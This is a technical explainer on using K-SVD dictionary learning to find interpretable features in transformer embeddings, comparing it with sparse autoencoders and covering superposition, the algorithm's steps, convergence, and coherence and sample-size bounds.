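# Using K-SVD dictionary learning to find interpretable features in transformer embeddings

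## The problem of decomposing transformer embeddings

K-SVD is a dictionary learning algorithm. Given a large collection of vectors, it looks for a set of directions such that a weighted sum of only a few of them approximates each vector. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) introduced it in signal processing, for images and similar data. Since 2025, a group led from Stanford University has applied it to the internal vectors of transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models and many vision models. The group aims to make these vectors interpretable. If the directions match concepts that a person can name, then the few directions used for a vector give a readable account of what the model represents at that point. Most researchers use sparse autoencoders for this, so any case for K-SVD has to justify using it instead of, or alongside, a sparse autoencoder.

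### Embeddings and their coordinates

A transformer splits its input into pieces, which are tokens (words or parts of words) for text and small square patches for images. It represents each piece as a list of numbers, which each layer updates. The list at a given layer is the piece's embedding, which researchers also call an activation. Some vision models also have an embedding for the whole image. An embedding's length, d, is 768 in the base version of BERT, an early language model from Google, and 2,304 in Google's later Gemma-2-2B.

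A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of someone asking a language model, "Can you tell me about Java?" The word can mean a programming language or an Indonesian island, and the embedding of the token "Java" should reflect the difference. However, single coordinates rarely correspond to a concept such as programming, with a large value whenever the text is about it and a value near zero otherwise.

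*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why there is no reason to expect concepts to line up with the individual coordinates of an embedding. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read the embedding by the inverse of M, the coordinates change but the model's computation stays the same. Nothing in the computation therefore favours one set of axes over another. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines BERT's coordinates one by one and finds no clear meaning in them.

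In some parts of a transformer the axes do matter, because a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately. Researchers call these coordinates neurons. Even neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they mix concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpreters would prefer monosemantic features, which are directions in embedding space that each stand for one concept a person can name.

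### Superposition

The leading explanation for the mixing is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d, so a model that gives each feature one of these directions can store far more than d features. Because the directions overlap, a reading of one feature picks up a little of every other feature present. This interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any one time. On this view, the embedding of "Java" is a sum with a large amount of "programming language", perhaps some "question" and some "proper noun", and none of the thousands of other concepts the model can represent.

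Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks, including one trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that a model can keep its features at right angles until they outnumber its dimensions, after which their directions have to overlap.

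It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Other work describes concepts that seem to fill a plane or a curved surface instead of a single direction. Superposition is therefore best treated as a working assumption, and a method that relies on it has to be justified by its results.

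### The dictionary learning problem

If an embedding is a sum of a few features, one can try to work backwards from many such sums to the features themselves. Put n embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix Y. The unknowns are a dictionary D, whose m columns are the atoms, and a matrix X, whose columns are the sparse codes. Each code lists how much of each atom goes into one embedding. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, state the problem as follows:

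minimise ‖Y − DX‖² over D and X, subject to ‖dⱼ‖ = 1 for every atom and ‖xᵢ‖₀ ≤ k for every code.

We minimise the total squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared entries of Y − DX. The condition on ‖dⱼ‖ gives every atom length one. Without it, doubling an atom and halving its coefficients would leave DX unchanged. Each code xᵢ may have at most k non-zero coefficients, and ‖xᵢ‖₀ denotes their number.

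| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Gemma-2-2B in Valentin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| d | embedding dimension | 2,304 |
| m | number of atoms | 4,096 or 16,384 |
| k | non-zero coefficients allowed per embedding | 20, 40 or 80 |
| n | number of embeddings | 2.6 million |

There are more atoms than dimensions, as superposition requires, and far more embeddings than atoms.

Without the limit k, the problem has no unique solution. Any dictionary whose atoms span the space, including one made of random directions, can reproduce every embedding exactly, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one such dictionary to another. Even with a fixed dictionary, infinitely many codes produce the same vector when there are more atoms than dimensions.

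Suppose, for example, that embeddings have two coordinates and the dictionary holds three atoms: "programming" at (1, 0), "island" at (0, 1) and "coffee" at (0.6, 0.8). If the embedding of "Java" in some sentence is (1.2, 1.6), it equals twice the coffee atom. It also equals 1.2 times programming plus 1.6 times island, or any weighted average of these two combinations. Setting k to 1 leaves only the coffee solution. Using this limit assumes that the sparsest code is the correct one, but it would be wrong if the sentence were about software engineers on an Indonesian island.

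Sparsity makes a unique solution possible but does not guarantee it. Whether the data determine the dictionary depends on d, m, k and n, on noise, and on how similar the atoms are. The order of the atoms is always arbitrary, and so is each atom's sign, because flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficients leaves the sum unchanged.

Finding the best code is also hard in practice. There are about 7 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 atoms out of 4,096, and the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. All the methods in use find approximate solutions.

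### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approaches the same problem with a small neural network that has one hidden layer. The second half of the network, the decoder, is a dictionary in the sense just given. It rebuilds an embedding y as ŷ = Dx + b, where b is a constant vector that the network learns along with everything else. The first half, the encoder, computes the code x. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder and its training objective are:

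x = ReLU(W(y − b) + c), minimising ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖x‖₁.

W is a learned matrix with one row per atom, c is a learned vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The term ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and penalising it during training drives many coefficients to zero. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that should be large. Its weight, λ, controls the number of non-zero coefficients only indirectly, and whoever trains the SAE has to tune it.

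Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, working at OpenAI, avoided both problems with a different rule:

x = TopK(W(y − b)), minimising ‖y − ŷ‖².

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, which limits the number of nonzero entries, as in the dictionary learning problem. In tests, it gave better reconstructions than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, and the advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder.

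Either way, the encoder predicts the code with one matrix multiplication and a fixed rule, using the same trained W for every embedding. K-SVD has no encoder, so it searches the dictionary separately for a combination of atoms that fits each embedding. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a shared encoder can fall short of solving for each input separately. They also caution that closing this gap does not show that the codes pick out the intended features, a caution that applies to K-SVD as much as to any improved SAE.

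### From signal processing to language models

When Aharon and colleagues published K-SVD, researchers had been learning dictionaries from data for about a decade, mostly to compress or clean up images. They introduced a new way of refitting the atoms, which they presented as a generalisation of k-means clustering. K-means represents each data point by its nearest cluster centre, which is equivalent to a code whose only non-zero coefficient is one. K-SVD instead represents each point as a weighted sum of several atoms, but it still alternates between coding the points and refitting the atoms.

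Ten years later, Arora, Li and colleagues applied the algorithm to language in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). They worked with static word vectors, an older kind of embedding that gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. They argued mathematically that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly an average of the vectors its senses would have had on their own, weighted by how often the word is used in each sense.

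To test this, they made up ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, trained vectors for the invented words and compared these with the predicted averages. With GloVe, a standard method for making word vectors, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for 1,000 pairs and still 0.77 for 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. This is stronger evidence than a toy network provides, since people actually used embeddings of this kind and the right answer is known in advance. But it only establishes a superposition of word senses in static vectors, which is narrower than a superposition of features inside a transformer.

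Arora and colleagues then ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional word vectors, using about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. They interpreted each atom by its closest words. One was close to "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "symphony", and another to "membrane" and "mitochondria". The five atoms for "tie" corresponded to clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera voices. The opera atom is a mistake, and they report that the last one or two atoms were often wrong in this way. Allowing more than five atoms per word often captured further senses, but also added many atoms that matched none of the word's senses. They discarded around 100 seemingly meaningless atoms, which were either used for a very large number of words or had no words near them.

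As a practical check, a program based on the atoms was tested on picking out the true senses of an ambiguous word from a list of 20 candidates. When it returned four answers per word, 65% of its answers were right and it found 75% of the true senses, performing about as well as non-native English speakers.

Unlike static vectors, a transformer's embeddings of a word vary with the words around it. Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary for all twelve layers of BERT. They used a related method rather than K-SVD itself, one that allows only non-negative coefficients and computes them with an iterative algorithm called FISTA. One atom tracked "left" as a verb meaning "departed". At the bottom of the network, its coefficient was no higher for the verb than for other uses of "left". By layer 4, a simple classifier using only this coefficient could distinguish the verb from the other uses with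 an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT trained specifically to tag parts of speech. Other atoms responded to patterns nobody had been looking for, such as a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets.

Researchers turned to SAEs in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them on two small Pythia models. They had GPT-4 describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. SAE features scored higher than single coordinates and directions from older statistical methods such as principal component analysis, although the lead shrank towards the last layers. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into up to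 131,072 features.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary learning methods before choosing the SAE. They chose it partly because it scales easily to very large datasets, and theirs had 8 billion data points. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features from the embeddings that the model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder closely resembles a layer of the model, so it should have similar abilities.

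Larger SAEs followed within a year. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.

In May 2025, Valentin and colleagues at Stanford and the driverless-car company Waymo released a new version of K-SVD called Double-Batch K-SVD, or DB-KSVD. They revised the paper in April 2026 and presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Finding the best code is NP-hard, but an SAE's encoder chooses a code with one linear map and a fixed rule, so they thought a more careful search might lead to a better dictionary. They tried this on embeddings from Gemma-2-2B, a small Pythia model and the DINOv2 vision models, keeping the 2006 algorithm's two alternating steps but changing how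 they are computed.

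## How K-SVD works, step by step

K-SVD's atoms are like the cluster centres in k-means, except that an embedding can belong to several clusters at once, with positive or negative weights.

This overlap between clusters complicates the refitting step. K-means assigns each point to one centre, so it can move each centre to the mean of its points independently of the others. In K-SVD, the embedding of "Java" may use both a "programming language" atom and a "question" atom, and changing one atom changes what is left for the other to fit. K-SVD therefore updates the atoms one at a time, fitting each to the part of the embeddings that the other atoms don't account for.

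Aharon and colleagues named K-SVD by analogy with k-means, which updates its centres by computing K means. K-SVD instead updates its atoms by computing K singular value decompositions (SVDs), a standard way of factorising a matrix. The capital K is the number of atoms, written m above, not the sparsity k. When K-SVD is restricted in the same way as k-means, its atom update reduces to taking a mean.

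### The loop

```
Input: embeddings Y, number of atoms m, sparsity k, number of rounds T

 1  D ← m starting atoms, each of length one
 2  repeat T times:
 3      for each embedding yᵢ:                        (sparse coding)
 4          xᵢ ← a code with at most k non-zero coefficients
                 that makes ‖yᵢ − Dxᵢ‖² small
 5      for each atom j = 1, …, m:                    (atom update)
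 6          Ω ← the embeddings whose codes use atom j
 7          if Ω is empty: replace atom j, go to the next atom
 8          E ← Y_Ω − D X_Ω + dⱼ xⱼ_Ω
 9          σ, u, v ← first singular value of E, with its left
                      and right singular vectors
10          dⱼ ← u,   xⱼ_Ω ← σvᵀ
11  return D
```

Y_Ω and X_Ω are the columns of Y and X for the embeddings in Ω, and xⱼ_Ω is the row of these embeddings' coefficients for atom j. Aharon and colleagues used some of the data vectors, scaled to length one, as the starting atoms.

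Line 4 decides which atoms each embedding uses, a set called the code's support. Lines 6 to 10 then change the atoms and the sizes of the coefficients, but they never add an atom to an embedding's support. Aharon and colleagues considered skipping the coding step in line 4 and repeating only the atom updates, but concluded that this would trap the algorithm in a local minimum because the supports would stay as they were in the first round.

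### Sparse coding

With the dictionary D fixed, we look separately for each embedding y's code x, the vector with at most k non-zero coefficients that minimises ‖y − Dx‖². The hard part is choosing the support, meaning which coefficients are non-zero. If we knew the support, we could calculate the coefficients directly with the ordinary least-squares formula.

Finding the best code is NP-hard, which we can show using a puzzle called exact cover. The puzzle is to decide, given a list of three-element subsets of d objects, whether some d/3 of them contain every object exactly once. To turn this into a coding problem, we can make each subset an atom with three equal non-zero coordinates, one for each of its objects, and use a vector of d ones as the embedding. A code with d/3 atoms covers at most d coordinates, so it can reproduce the embedding exactly only if its atoms do not overlap, which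 means that the subsets solve the puzzle. A fast method for finding the best code in every case would therefore solve every exact-cover puzzle quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. This argument concerns the worst case, and the problem is much easier for many particular dictionaries.

K-SVD works with any method that returns a code with a fixed number of coefficients. Valentin and colleagues use matching pursuit because it is cheap to compute. It builds the code for one embedding as follows:

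```
1  r ← y,   x ← 0
2  repeat k times:
3      j ← the atom with the largest |⟨r, dⱼ⟩|
4      a ← ⟨r, dⱼ⟩
5      xⱼ ← xⱼ + a
6      r ← r − a dⱼ
```

Line 1 starts with an empty code, so the residual r, the part still unexplained, is the whole embedding. Line 3 compares the residual with every atom through the inner product ⟨r, dⱼ⟩, which measures how far the residual extends in the atom's direction. Line 4 stores the selected atom's inner product, line 5 adds it to that atom's coefficient, and line 6 subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual.

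Because atoms have length one, line 6 reduces the squared error by exactly ⟨r, dⱼ⟩². Line 3 therefore selects the atom that lowers the error most in a single step. It needs the absolute value because an inner product of −5 reduces the error by 25, while an inner product of 2 reduces it by only 4. The formula in Valentin and colleagues' paper omits the absolute value, so it would select the atom with inner product 2. The standard rule, as given in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), includes it.

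Choosing the best atom at each step does not always lead to the best code. If the atoms are a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), the best code for the embedding (1, 1, 0) with k = 2 is a + b, which has no error. But matching pursuit starts with c, because its inner product with the embedding is 1.33, compared with 1 for a and b. This leaves a residual of (0.11, 0.11, −0.44). Atoms a and b then tie, and choosing either gives a final squared error of 0.21.

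Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) chooses atoms by the same rule but adds a step. After each choice, it discards the coefficients found so far and refits all of them together by least squares. If D_S contains the atoms chosen so far, the new coefficients are

x_S = (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹ D_Sᵀ y,

and the residual is y − D_S x_S. In the example, matching pursuit gives c a coefficient of 1.33 and a one of 0.11. OMP revises these to 1.2 and 0.2, which lowers the squared error slightly, to 0.20. It cannot reach zero, because it never drops an atom once it has chosen it.

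Refitting also leaves the residual orthogonal to every atom chosen so far, so OMP never picks the same atom twice. In plain matching pursuit, the residual is orthogonal only to the latest atom, so the algorithm can return to an earlier one, and k steps may yield fewer than k different atoms. OMP usually gives a better approximation for the same number of atoms, but each step takes more computation.

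Another variant tries each remaining atom and picks the one that leaves the smallest error after refitting. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* reports slightly better approximations with it. Leclaire and Lebrun (2012), in *An implementation and detailed analysis of the K-SVD image denoising algorithm*, use this variant to remove noise from photographs.

### Updating an atom

Once every embedding has a code, K-SVD turns to the atoms. For atom j it collects only the embeddings that use it, takes their current errors, and adds back what the atom contributed. The resulting matrix E, in line 8 of the loop, shows what these embeddings would lack if the atom did not exist. K-SVD then looks for the unit-length atom d and the row of coefficients x that together fill this gap best:

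minimise ‖E − dx‖² over d and x, subject to ‖d‖ = 1.

The product dx is a rank-one matrix, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The SVD solves this problem exactly. It writes E as a sum of rank-one matrices, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in order of decreasing size, and the first is the best rank-one fit. The new atom is u₁, the new coefficients are σ₁v₁ᵀ, and the remaining squared error is σ₂² + σ₃² + ….

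Suppose that two embeddings use the atom (1, 0), with coefficients 3 and 1, and that their current errors are (0, 1) and (0, 3). The squared error is 1 + 9 = 10. Adding back the atom's contributions, (3, 0) and (1, 0), gives the columns of E:

(3, 1) and (1, 3).

The largest singular value of this matrix is 4, and its left and right singular vectors are both (1, 1)/√2. The new atom is therefore (1, 1)/√2, and both coefficients become 4/√2, or about 2.83. The atom now contributes (2, 2) to each embedding. This leaves errors of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the squared error falls from 10 to 4.

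Valentin and colleagues' paper has a minus sign where line 8 has a plus before dⱼxⱼ_Ω. With the minus sign, the columns in the example would be (−3, 1) and (−1, 3), the new atom would be (1, −1)/√2, and the squared error would rise to 36. An algorithm that did this could hardly learn anything, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint, and anyone who implements the method from the paper needs to correct it.

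Restricting E to the embeddings that already use the atom keeps the codes sparse. If E covered the whole dataset, the best rank-one fit would give almost every embedding a non-zero coefficient for the atom.

K-SVD uses only the first piece of the SVD, so an implementation does not need to compute the rest. Leclaire and Lebrun find this piece with the power method, which alternates between two calculations. It first computes the best atom for the current coefficients by multiplying E by them and scaling the result to length one. It then computes the best coefficients for that atom by taking the atom's inner product with each column of E. They repeat both calculations up to 100 times.

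Often very few repetitions are enough. In the example, which starts from the old coefficients, the first repetition reduces the squared error from 10 to 4.71 and the second reduces it to 4.05. *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, by Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad, therefore replaces the exact SVD with a much faster approximation. This version, called approximate K-SVD, uses one repetition per atom in each round. The free toolboxes on the *Matlab Tools* page include both the exact and approximate versions.

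### Other ways of refitting the atoms

The coding step in K-SVD was not new in 2006. An earlier algorithm, the method of optimal directions (MOD), already alternated between OMP and a dictionary update. The difference is that MOD holds all the coefficients fixed during the update and solves for all the atoms at once:

D ← YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

MOD then scales each atom to length one. The resulting dictionary is the best possible one for the given coefficients, but those coefficients were chosen to suit the old atoms. K-SVD updates an atom and its coefficients together, so the next atom's update uses the improved values. MOD also has to invert an m × m matrix, which Aharon and colleagues considered nearly impractical for very large dictionaries.

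A gradient step holds the coefficients fixed as well, but moves the atoms only part of the way. It adds to each atom a small multiple η of the errors of the embeddings that use it, weighted by their coefficients:

D ← D + η(Y − DX)Xᵀ.

Gradient descent improves an SAE's decoder with small steps of this general kind, while also adjusting the encoder. It requires tuning a step size, which MOD and K-SVD don't have.

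The table shows how the methods differ on the worked example. It lists each method's atom, scaled to length one, and the coefficients, rescaled to match.

| Update | New atom | Coefficients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 3 and 1 | 10 |
| Gradient step, η = 0.01 | (1.00, 0.06) | 3.01 and 1.00 | 9.32 |
| MOD | (0.86, 0.51) | 3.50 and 1.17 | 6.40 |
| Approximate K-SVD | (0.86, 0.51) | 3.09 and 2.40 | 4.71 |
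| K-SVD | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 and 2.83 | 4.00 |

MOD and approximate K-SVD produce the same atom here, but only K-SVD also updates the coefficients. A gradient step with η = 0.1 would produce this atom too. More generally, approximate K-SVD without its coefficient update is equivalent to a gradient step with a suitable step size for each atom, as Ruetz and Schnass (2023) describe in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*.

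When updating only one atom, K-SVD fits the data at least as well as MOD, because the SVD finds the best rank-one fit and MOD's solution is also a rank-one fit. This is no longer guaranteed when many atoms overlap, because MOD accounts for all the overlaps at once, while K-SVD handles them one at a time.

Aharon and colleagues compared K-SVD with MOD and a gradient-based method on artificial data made from a known dictionary. They generated 1,500 vectors in 20 dimensions, each a combination of three atoms from a random dictionary of 50, and added different amounts of noise. They ran each method for up to 80 rounds and counted a true atom as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some learned atom was above 0.99. K-SVD recovered the most atoms, although the gradient-based method came closer with a smaller dictionary and more rounds. The test favours dictionary learning in general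 because the data were sparse combinations of a fixed set of atoms, which is only a hypothesis for transformer embeddings.

### Convergence

An atom update never raises the total squared error as long as the supports stay fixed, because the old atom with its old coefficients is one possible rank-one fit and the SVD returns the best one. The same is true of approximate K-SVD if it starts from the current coefficients, because each half of the repetition is a best fit. The update also cannot increase the number of non-zero coefficients, since it only changes the coefficients of embeddings that already use the atom.

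The coding step has no such guarantee. Matching pursuit and OMP build each code from scratch, ignoring the previous round's code, which may have been better. In the example with three atoms, suppose a round ends with the embedding coded as a + b, with no error. In the next round, matching pursuit begins with c again and raises the squared error to 0.21. Aharon and colleagues suggest refitting the coefficients on the old support and keeping the better of that code and the new one. With this check, the total error can never rise. They did not need it in their own experiments, where the algorithm always converged.

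If the coding step always found the best code, the error would never rise, and because it cannot fall below zero, it would settle at some value. Aharon and colleagues conclude that K-SVD would then reach a local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve. Schnass (2013), in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, agrees, but adds that with approximate coding the guarantee fails in general, except when k is 1. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* says that dictionary learning algorithms in general guarantee at best a stationary point, where the error is level to first order but which need not be a minimum.

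Even a true local minimum may be a poor solution. For example, two atoms may represent the same feature while a third represents a mixture of two others. Small changes to any one atom might then increase the error, even though a much better dictionary exists. K-means has the same weakness, and the usual remedy for both is to run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the best result.

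Ruetz and Schnass analyse how MOD and a form of approximate K-SVD converge from a good starting point. They use a simpler coding rule that selects all k atoms at once, taking those with the largest absolute inner products. They assume that a true dictionary generated the data, that its atoms overlap little, and that the signs of the coefficients are random. If every starting atom is close enough to its true counterpart, each round on fresh data shrinks the remaining distance by at least a quarter, with high probability, until the dictionary reaches a chosen accuracy.

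"Close enough" means a distance of the order of 1/log m, which is about 0.12 for 4,096 atoms. By comparison, two atoms at right angles are 1.41 apart. The constants in the theorem can make the permitted distance far smaller. A more distant start can also work if each starting atom points towards only one true atom. But Ruetz and Schnass note that no theorem guarantees recovery from an arbitrary start when the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. Nobody knows the true dictionary for transformer embeddings, or whether one exists, so nobody can check whether a starting point meets these conditions.

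Another problem is that the true dictionary may not minimise the error, so even perfect optimisation could miss it. In Schnass's example, the true atoms are all at right angles and each data vector combines two of them with equal weight, but the algorithm is allowed only one atom per vector. Tilting one true atom slightly towards another then lowers the average error. Schnass shows that the true dictionary can be a local minimum if the coefficients of each vector fall off quickly enough after the first k.

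### Unused and near-duplicate atoms

Aharon and colleagues add two repairs to help the algorithm escape poor solutions. The first replaces atoms that few or no embeddings use. Such an atom wastes a place in the dictionary, and if no embedding uses it, line 8 has no errors to fit it to. They replace it with the embedding that the rest of the dictionary reconstructs worst, scaled to length one. The new atom can reconstruct at least that embedding exactly, and later updates can adapt it to similar ones.

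The other repair removes near-duplicates. If the absolute inner product of two atoms exceeds a threshold, the algorithm deletes one and again replaces it with the worst-reconstructed data vector. The absolute value is necessary because an atom's sign is arbitrary. Both repairs can temporarily raise the error, because embeddings that relied on the deleted atom need new codes.

Aharon and colleagues justify the replacements by assuming that all atoms are about equally important. That assumption is reasonable for small patches of photographs, but less so for language, where a model may represent some concepts that appear in only a handful of texts. A strict rule about unused atoms could delete a correct atom because its concept is rare, and the worst-reconstructed embedding may be an outlier unlike the others. The threshold for duplicates involves a similar trade-off, since two closely related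 concepts may have similar directions. These repairs are not part of the basic loop, and near-duplicates are common in the dictionaries that Valentin and colleagues learned from Gemma-2-2B.

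## Choosing the number of atoms, the sparsity and the sample size

Before running K-SVD, we have to choose the number of atoms m, the number k of non-zero coefficients per embedding, and the number n of embeddings to collect. The model determines only the embedding dimension d. A poor choice can make it impossible for any algorithm to recover the true atoms, even if the embeddings are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions. If k is too large, several codes may explain the same embedding equally well. If m is too large for the available data, each atom appears in too few embeddings to determine its direction.

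### Sparsity and coherence

Suppose first that we know the true dictionary and only need to find the codes. How hard this is depends on how similar the atoms are. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. It is 0 if all the atoms are at right angles, and 1 if two of them lie on the same line. If an embedding is an exact sum of k atoms, its code is unique and OMP finds it whenever

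k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

*Orthogonal Matching Pursuit under the Restricted Isometry Property* (2015) credits this result to Joel Tropp and gives it in the equivalent form μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The condition comes from comparing inner products. Let a be the size of the largest coefficient in the code. The inner product of the embedding with that coefficient's atom has size at least a − (k − 1)μa, because each of the other k − 1 atoms can cancel at most μa of it. For an atom outside the code, the inner product has size at most kμa. The first bound exceeds the second exactly when the condition holds, so OMP first picks an atom in the code. The residual is then another combination of the same k atoms, so the same argument applies at the next step. In the earlier example where matching pursuit chose the wrong atom, the coherence was 2/3, so the condition held only for k = 1.

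A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions cannot have a coherence of 0. The Welch bound gives the lowest value possible:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms, the bound is √(1,792 / (2,304 × 4,095)), or about 0.0138. A dictionary that reached it would satisfy the condition for any k below ½(1 + 72.6) = 36.8. The table gives the same calculation for other dictionaries that Valentin and colleagues learned.

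| Model | d | m | Lowest possible coherence | Largest k with a guarantee | k in the published runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 4,096 | 0.014 | 36 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.019 | 26 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 4,096 | 0.033 | 15 | 20, 40, 80 |
| DINOv2-B | 768 | 4,096 | 0.033 | 15 | 16, 32, 64 |
| DINOv2-S | 384 | 4,096 | 0.049 | 10 | 16, 32, 64 |

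Adding atoms lowers the limit only slowly. As m grows, the Welch bound approaches 1/√d, so the limit for Gemma-2-2B never falls below 24. The dimension matters more, because the limit grows roughly in proportion to √d. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2012) calls this restriction the "square-root bottleneck".

In the table, only the runs on Gemma-2-2B with k = 20 are within the limit, and the guarantee would cover them only if the dictionary were ideal. Real dictionaries are much worse. A single pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of 1/3 or more reduces the guaranteed k to 1, and the dictionaries learned from Gemma-2-2B contain almost parallel atoms.

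### Why runs beyond the limit can still succeed

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It guarantees success for every possible embedding, including one where the other atoms all interfere as strongly as possible in the same direction. For example, an embedding might combine 80 atoms with coefficients of size 1, from an ideal dictionary with a coherence of 0.0138. In the worst case, their contributions to the embedding's inner product with a wrong atom add up to 80 × 0.0138 = 1.10, so matching pursuit could choose that atom over a correct one. But if the signs of the contributions are random, most of the interference cancels out. Its typical size is √80 × 0.0138, or about 0.12, and even the largest value among 4,000 wrong atoms is usually below about 0.5. The correct atoms have inner products near 1, so matching pursuit would normally start with one of them.

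Schnass (2018), in *Average performance of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) for sparse approximation*, turns this idea into a theorem. If the signs are random and the coefficients shrink by a constant factor from one to the next, OMP finds the right atoms with high probability for k up to the order of 1/μ², apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/μ. For an ideal dictionary, k can therefore grow almost in proportion to d. The theorem's constants are too conservative to cover k = 80 for Gemma-2-2B, so it is more useful for showing how the limit scales than for calculating it.

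Coherence also depends only on the most similar pair of atoms. Two near-duplicate atoms make it hard to code the embeddings that use them, but may have little effect on other embeddings. For this reason, Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" and suggest the restricted isometry property, which considers whole groups of atoms, as a finer measure.

Exceeding the limit can still make the learned patterns less accurate. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) reports a test on artificial data made from ten known patterns. The coherence between patterns was 0.31, which puts the limit at about 2.1 active patterns in any one place. Below that limit, the patterns learned by a variant of the sparse autoencoder had an average cosine similarity to the true ones of between 0.82 and 0.94. With about five active patterns, the similarity was only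 0.56, compared with 0.33 before training.

These results don't determine the correct k, which depends on how many features the model combines in an embedding. Nor can we choose k by minimising reconstruction error, because a larger k nearly always lowers the error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that SAEs learn the wrong features when k is wrong. If k is too low, the SAE blends features that often occur together, because a blended atom reconstructs more with a single coefficient. If k is too high, it finds other solutions that also mix features. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features. It didn't test K-SVD, but K-SVD minimises the same kind of error, so blending features also lowers its error when k is too low.

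### How many samples the atoms need

When the dictionary is also unknown, the number of embeddings matters. At a minimum, every atom has to appear in one of them. If all atoms are equally common, this takes on the order of (m/k) log m embeddings, or about 8,000 for 16,384 atoms and k = 20. But a concept that appears in one token per million would appear in only one or two of 1.3 million embeddings.

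Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, prove a stronger limit that applies to every algorithm. They assume random supports, Gaussian noise and a dictionary that keeps sparse codes well separated. Add up the squared distances between the true atoms and the learned ones. Once n is reasonably large, no algorithm can guarantee an expected total below about

m² / (1,600 · SNR · n).

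SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, here the average energy of the sparse sum divided by that of the noise. To keep the total error constant, n has to grow with the square of m, and further if the embeddings are noisier. But the total covers more atoms when m is larger, so the bound only requires n to grow in proportion to m to keep the average error per atom constant. Only a separate bound for very noisy data needs Gaussian coefficients, although Valentin and colleagues describe this result as assuming them.

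A lower bound like this can rule out recovery but cannot guarantee it. With 1.3 million embeddings and an SNR of 1, the bound on the total error is 0.008 for 4,096 atoms and 0.13 for 16,384. Randomly chosen atoms would each have an error of about 2, so the bound does not rule out almost perfect recovery at either size.

Results that do guarantee recovery require far more data or stronger assumptions. Schnass (2013) shows that K-SVD's objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary if n/log n is on the order of m³d, where n is the number of samples, m the number of atoms and d the embedding dimension. For Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 atoms, m³d is about 10¹⁴. Her experiments suggest that this is more data than necessary. In theory, the distance from the local minimum to the true dictionary shrinks with the fourth root of n, but in her tests with 4 to 16 dimensions it shrank with the square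 root.

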